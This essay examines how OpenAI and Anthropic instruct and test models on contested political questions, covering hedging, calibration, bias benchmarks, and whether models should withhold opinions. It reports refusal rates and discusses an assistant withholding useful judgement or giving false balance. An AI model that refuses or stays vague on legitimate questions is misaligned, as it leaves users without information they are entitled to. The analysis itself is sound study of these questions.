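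Contested questions often have parts with a correct answer. A model's answer on whether a carbon tax is fair can't be scored, but its claim about how economists view the tax can be checked against a vote like the one Koehler used. A developer could discourage false balance by rewarding a model for estimating such splits accurately, using the kind of penalty Damani used. Predictions about a policy's effects can also be scored, though the results may take years and people may still dispute what caused them.

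For questions without known answers, a developer could train the model on questions that have them and hope the training carries over. Yeh's correction did carry over between sets of factual questions. But in Liu and Cohan's tests, the meaning of models' hedges shifted from one subject to another, and nobody can check the transfer to contested questions by calculating a calibration error.

The remaining option is to have people or AI judges rate the answers. Graders' preference for assertive text then becomes a problem again, because these questions have no answer key to correct it. Training might reward a confident opinion over an honest account of the disagreement. A developer can write grading instructions to prevent this, but must first decide what makes a good answer to a contested question.

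## Lab rules for contested topics

A developer that has no agreed correct answers to train on has to write down what a good answer looks like. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and Anthropic does it in a constitution for its model, Claude. Both companies train their models on these documents. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages, and Claude uses it to write training examples.

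### OpenAI's rules

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes reorganising it around five values. One of these, honesty and transparency, covers being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses that the user would like it, according to *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to an older one in philosophy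 and in practice.

The version of 27 October 2025 had detailed rules and many sample answers. Some of its wording may have changed since, but it shows how OpenAI approached the problem. OpenAI (2025) set different defaults for different kinds of question:

| Example | Default answer |
|---|---|
| "Is the Earth flat?" | Emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support |
| "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" | Answer plainly, without "false neutrality" |
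| "Should slavery be legal?" | State clearly that it is wrong |
| "Should euthanasia be legal?" | Describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance |
| "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" | Give the strongest arguments on each side |

When a topic had several significant views, OpenAI asked the model to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict. In the experiment on whether body language reveals lies, for example, most participants disagreed with the experts. The rule works well if "acceptance" means acceptance by experts, but if it means acceptance by the public, the model would give a lot of space to a belief that the evidence doesn't support. OpenAI also asked for particular attention to views backed by reliable sources, which helps.

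The sample answer on taxes states that higher taxes on the wealthy can raise revenue and that they "could discourage investment", but it leaves out how large each effect is and how much economists agree about it. Readers therefore can't tell from it how strong each argument is.

OpenAI's rule of thumb was to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. That fits the experiments, in which hedges helped mainly when people could act on them. OpenAI also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

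A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine when a model should hedge, because that also depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. Suppose a confident right answer scores 4 points, a hedged right answer 3, a withheld answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a confident wrong answer 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating it confidently scores 4p on average, hedging it scores 1 + 2p, and withholding it scores 2. Confidence is best when p is above 50% and withholding is best when p is below 50%, so hedging never comes out ahead. If a confident wrong answer instead loses 4 points, stating the answer confidently scores 8p − 4 on average, and hedging is best when p is between 50% and 83%. A company that wants its model to hedge therefore has to treat confident errors as much worse than hedged ones.

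OpenAI preferred phrases such as "I think" and "It might be", and told the model not to give percentages unless asked, though it allowed ranges for uncertain quantities. The experiments with human advisers give some reason to doubt this choice. People disagree widely about what such phrases mean, and they did not think less of advisers who gave a probability.

The same document lists five sources of uncertainty, including outdated information and unpredictable future events, but not disagreement among experts. It treats opinions separately. When someone asks for the model's opinion, the model should present its answer as subjective instead of uncertain, so it shouldn't call a wealth tax "possibly" fair.

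OpenAI has also relaxed its position on persuasion. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By October 2025, the model was supposed to argue back if a user wrote "Taxes are bad. Change my mind.", but it still wasn't supposed to steer users towards an agenda of its own.

### Anthropic's rules

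Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. It calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. Mowshowitz writes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that the honesty traits it sets out include being calibrated and non-manipulative. According to an online summary, *Claude's Constitution*, Claude should also be "free of epistemic cowardice", a term that usually refers to giving vague answers to avoid controversy.

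Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) had already given more specific guidance on politics. Claude should stay factually accurate on every topic, avoid unsolicited political opinions, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". If asked, it should make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms their supporters would recognise. Since early 2024, Anthropic has also trained its models on statements of character. In one of these, Claude is generally happy to offer opinions, except on controversial topics such as abortion and gun control.

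OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how a model should decline to give an opinion. Asked about affirmative action, OpenAI's model could answer "I don't have any opinions on that". Anthropic's character statement has Claude explain that offering an opinion isn't its place. Anthropic's approach seems more honest, because a model that picks the same side whenever someone forces it to choose has something like a leaning. A user who hears that the model has no opinions may not look for a slant in the rest of the answer.

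Both companies let other businesses override these defaults. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model then tells a user that affirmative action is "inherently contradictory". OpenAI conceded that the user may not know about the instruction. It set stricter limits for ChatGPT itself. Anthropic doesn't require businesses that build on Claude to follow its political standards, only its usage policy. People who use a campaign's chatbot therefore can't count on these rules, which is one reason to warn them about the AI itself.

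### Testing models for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". A version of GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 (unbiased) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

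The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. All of them did well on neutral and slightly slanted questions. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT answers presumably have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 did, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

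A month later, Anthropic compared six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help on the same topic, but from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model had refused.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
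| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini didn't. Anthropic had recently updated Claude's system prompt to encourage even-handed behaviour. It found that these instructions can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5 might have scored higher with them, although Gemini came top without any.

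Another concern is the use of Claude to grade Claude. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers, the two graders agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes some disagreements in which GPT-5 passed a pair even though one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

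A more basic problem is that an even-handed answer can be inaccurate. The graders looked for similar depth of analysis and strength of evidence in both answers. If the evidence favours one side, a model could lose marks for representing it honestly and pass by making both sides look equally well supported. The measure of opposing views also gives credit for caveats and words like "although", whether or not they are warranted. A model trained to do well on such a test could learn to present false balance.

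Both companies' tests score only the text of the answers, so they don't measure what readers come to believe. To measure that, researchers could show people the answers, ask them how experts are divided or what the evidence indicates, and compare their estimates with the facts. This would apply listener calibration to the parts of a contested question that have a correct answer.

OpenAI's broader follow-up, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), has the same limitation. It used 596 prompts to test how well models follow the whole Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The test covers 225 requirements and averages fewer than three prompts per requirement, so a model's total score is weak evidence of how it handles contested topics.

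### The dispute over reticence

OpenAI and Anthropic both defend reticence as respect for the user. OpenAI argued in 2025 that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, and that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". In a passage of the current Model Spec quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". Anthropic argues that a model fails to respect the user's independence if it argues more persuasively for one side.

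This argument is stronger when many people use the same model. Suppose 1,001 voters must decide a factual question, such as whether a flood barrier will work, and each follows an adviser who is right 80% of the time. If everyone has a different adviser and the advisers' mistakes are independent, about 200 voters will be misled and the majority will almost certainly be right. If everyone asks the same assistant, there is a 20% chance that all of them will be wrong. The average number of misled voters is the same in both cases, but when a shared assistant is wrong, there are no correctly informed voters to outvote them.

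Human advisers aren't really independent, because they read the same newspapers and can make the same mistake. In that case, an assistant with better information could improve the vote. On a question of values, the concern is more that people will stop reaching their own views than that everyone will be wrong.

Experiments on AI persuasion show that concern about influence is reasonable. In Wu's study, people's opinions moved 11 points towards the AI's side after they read one short answer. But the AI always took a side, so the result doesn't show how much less influence a balanced answer would have had.

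The argument against reticence is that silence can also mislead users. OpenAI's 2025 rules treated deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as "lying by omission". Anthropic's objection to epistemic cowardice and Imundo and Rapp's experiments on false balance in journalism also support this argument. In a Czech study by Bartoš and colleagues, the public greatly underestimated doctors' trust in COVID-19 vaccines, and showing people the true figure raised vaccination. An assistant that only said people hold different views on vaccines would not have corrected that mistake.

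A defender of reticence can reply that the assistant could have reported the doctors' views without giving its own. That is a good answer when somebody has surveyed the experts, but often nobody has. A user might want to know which of two conflicting studies used the better method, and the model's own assessment may be the most useful thing it can offer, especially if it gives reasons the user can check. As models get better at making such assessments, users will lose more when models withhold them. But if users have come to trust the model, its mistakes will also mislead more of them.

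It seems reasonable for a model to share its judgement of the evidence and keep its values to itself by default. The line between them isn't always clear, since deciding which harms a study should count is partly a value judgement. Drawing the line also influences people. OpenAI recognised that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Deciding that a question is open and should get two sides can have the same effect.

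OpenAI's rule is that the model should condemn slavery plainly, and almost everyone now agrees with that. But under a rule of neutrality on contested moral questions, an assistant in 1850 would have presented both sides. This is a serious objection to using present-day agreement to decide which questions count as contested. Letting the assistant give its own opinion wouldn't necessarily have helped, because it would have learned its values from the writing of the time and might have defended slavery.

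Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their models from sharing opinions. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies faced new procurement rules from the Trump administration and that complaints about bias had become a business risk. These pressures don't refute the argument from autonomy, but they might also lead a company to tell its model to stay neutral on questions where the evidence is clear.

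### The minimum wage in three versions

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether raising the minimum wage would cost jobs. The three answers below are invented, and their claims about studies only roughly summarize a large literature. The mistakes they might cause are inferred and have not been tested on readers.

**A confident answer**

> No. Raising the minimum wage doesn't cost jobs. Employers absorb the higher pay, and low-paid workers end up better off.

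A reader might wrongly infer that economists agree on this, or that it holds for a rise of any size. She might also conclude that the policy is good because the answer mentions no downside. Another model could pick different studies and write "Yes, it destroys jobs" in the same tone, and she couldn't tell from the wording which answer was better supported.

**An answer hedged throughout**

> It's hard to say. Raising the minimum wage might cost some jobs, but it possibly wouldn't. Some studies seem to suggest losses, while others may point the other way. It could depend on many factors, and experts disagree.

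This reader could conclude that nobody knows anything useful, and that heavy job losses are as likely as none. She might think that a rise of 2% is as uncertain as one of 100%. Or she might blame the assistant and search for the definitive answer it failed to find. She would probably picture economists as evenly divided, which is about right here. But if the assistant used the same wording about a carbon tax, that picture would be badly wrong, because nearly all the economists in Koehler's example agreed about that.

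**An answer that separates the questions**

> The effect of a minimum wage rise on jobs depends a lot on how large the rise is compared with local wages. Many studies of modest rises have found little change in total employment, though some have found losses among teenagers and other low-paid workers. A very large rise is more likely to cost jobs, but there are fewer examples to learn from. Economists are divided. When a University of Chicago panel voted on whether a higher minimum wage would make low-skilled jobs noticeably harder to find, 38% agreed, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. That vote is more than ten years old, so opinion may have shifted. Evidence can't settle whether higher pay for most low-paid workers is worth some lost jobs, because that is a question of values. I may have missed recent studies. If you tell me the place and the size of the rise you have in mind, I can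 look for closer evidence.

This answer shows the reader which doubts a search could resolve. She might find a newer vote or a study of her own city, but not a fact that decides whether the policy is worthwhile. For example, suppose a 10% rise affects 1,000 workers who each earn $20,000 a year, and 20 of them lose their jobs. The other 980 gain $2,000 each, or $1.96 million in total, while the 20 lose $400,000 between them. Someone who cares most about total pay will probably support the rise, while someone who cares most about those who end up worst off may oppose it, even though both accept the same forecast.

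The longer answer can still mislead. The panel voted on whether jobs would become "noticeably" harder to find, so an economist who expected small losses could have disagreed with the statement, but a reader who skims may take the 36% as the share who expect no losses. She may also take "a question of values" to mean that no argument about the policy is better than any other. People in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations more, whether or not the explanations were right, so the answer's length could make her too sure of the summary in its first paragraph.

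The bias tests might not distinguish the fully hedged answer from this one. Neither expresses a political opinion, favours one side or refuses to engage, and both acknowledge opposing views, so a grader that sees only the text could reasonably pass both. But they differ in what a reader could learn about the size of the rise, the split among economists and which part of the question is hers to decide.
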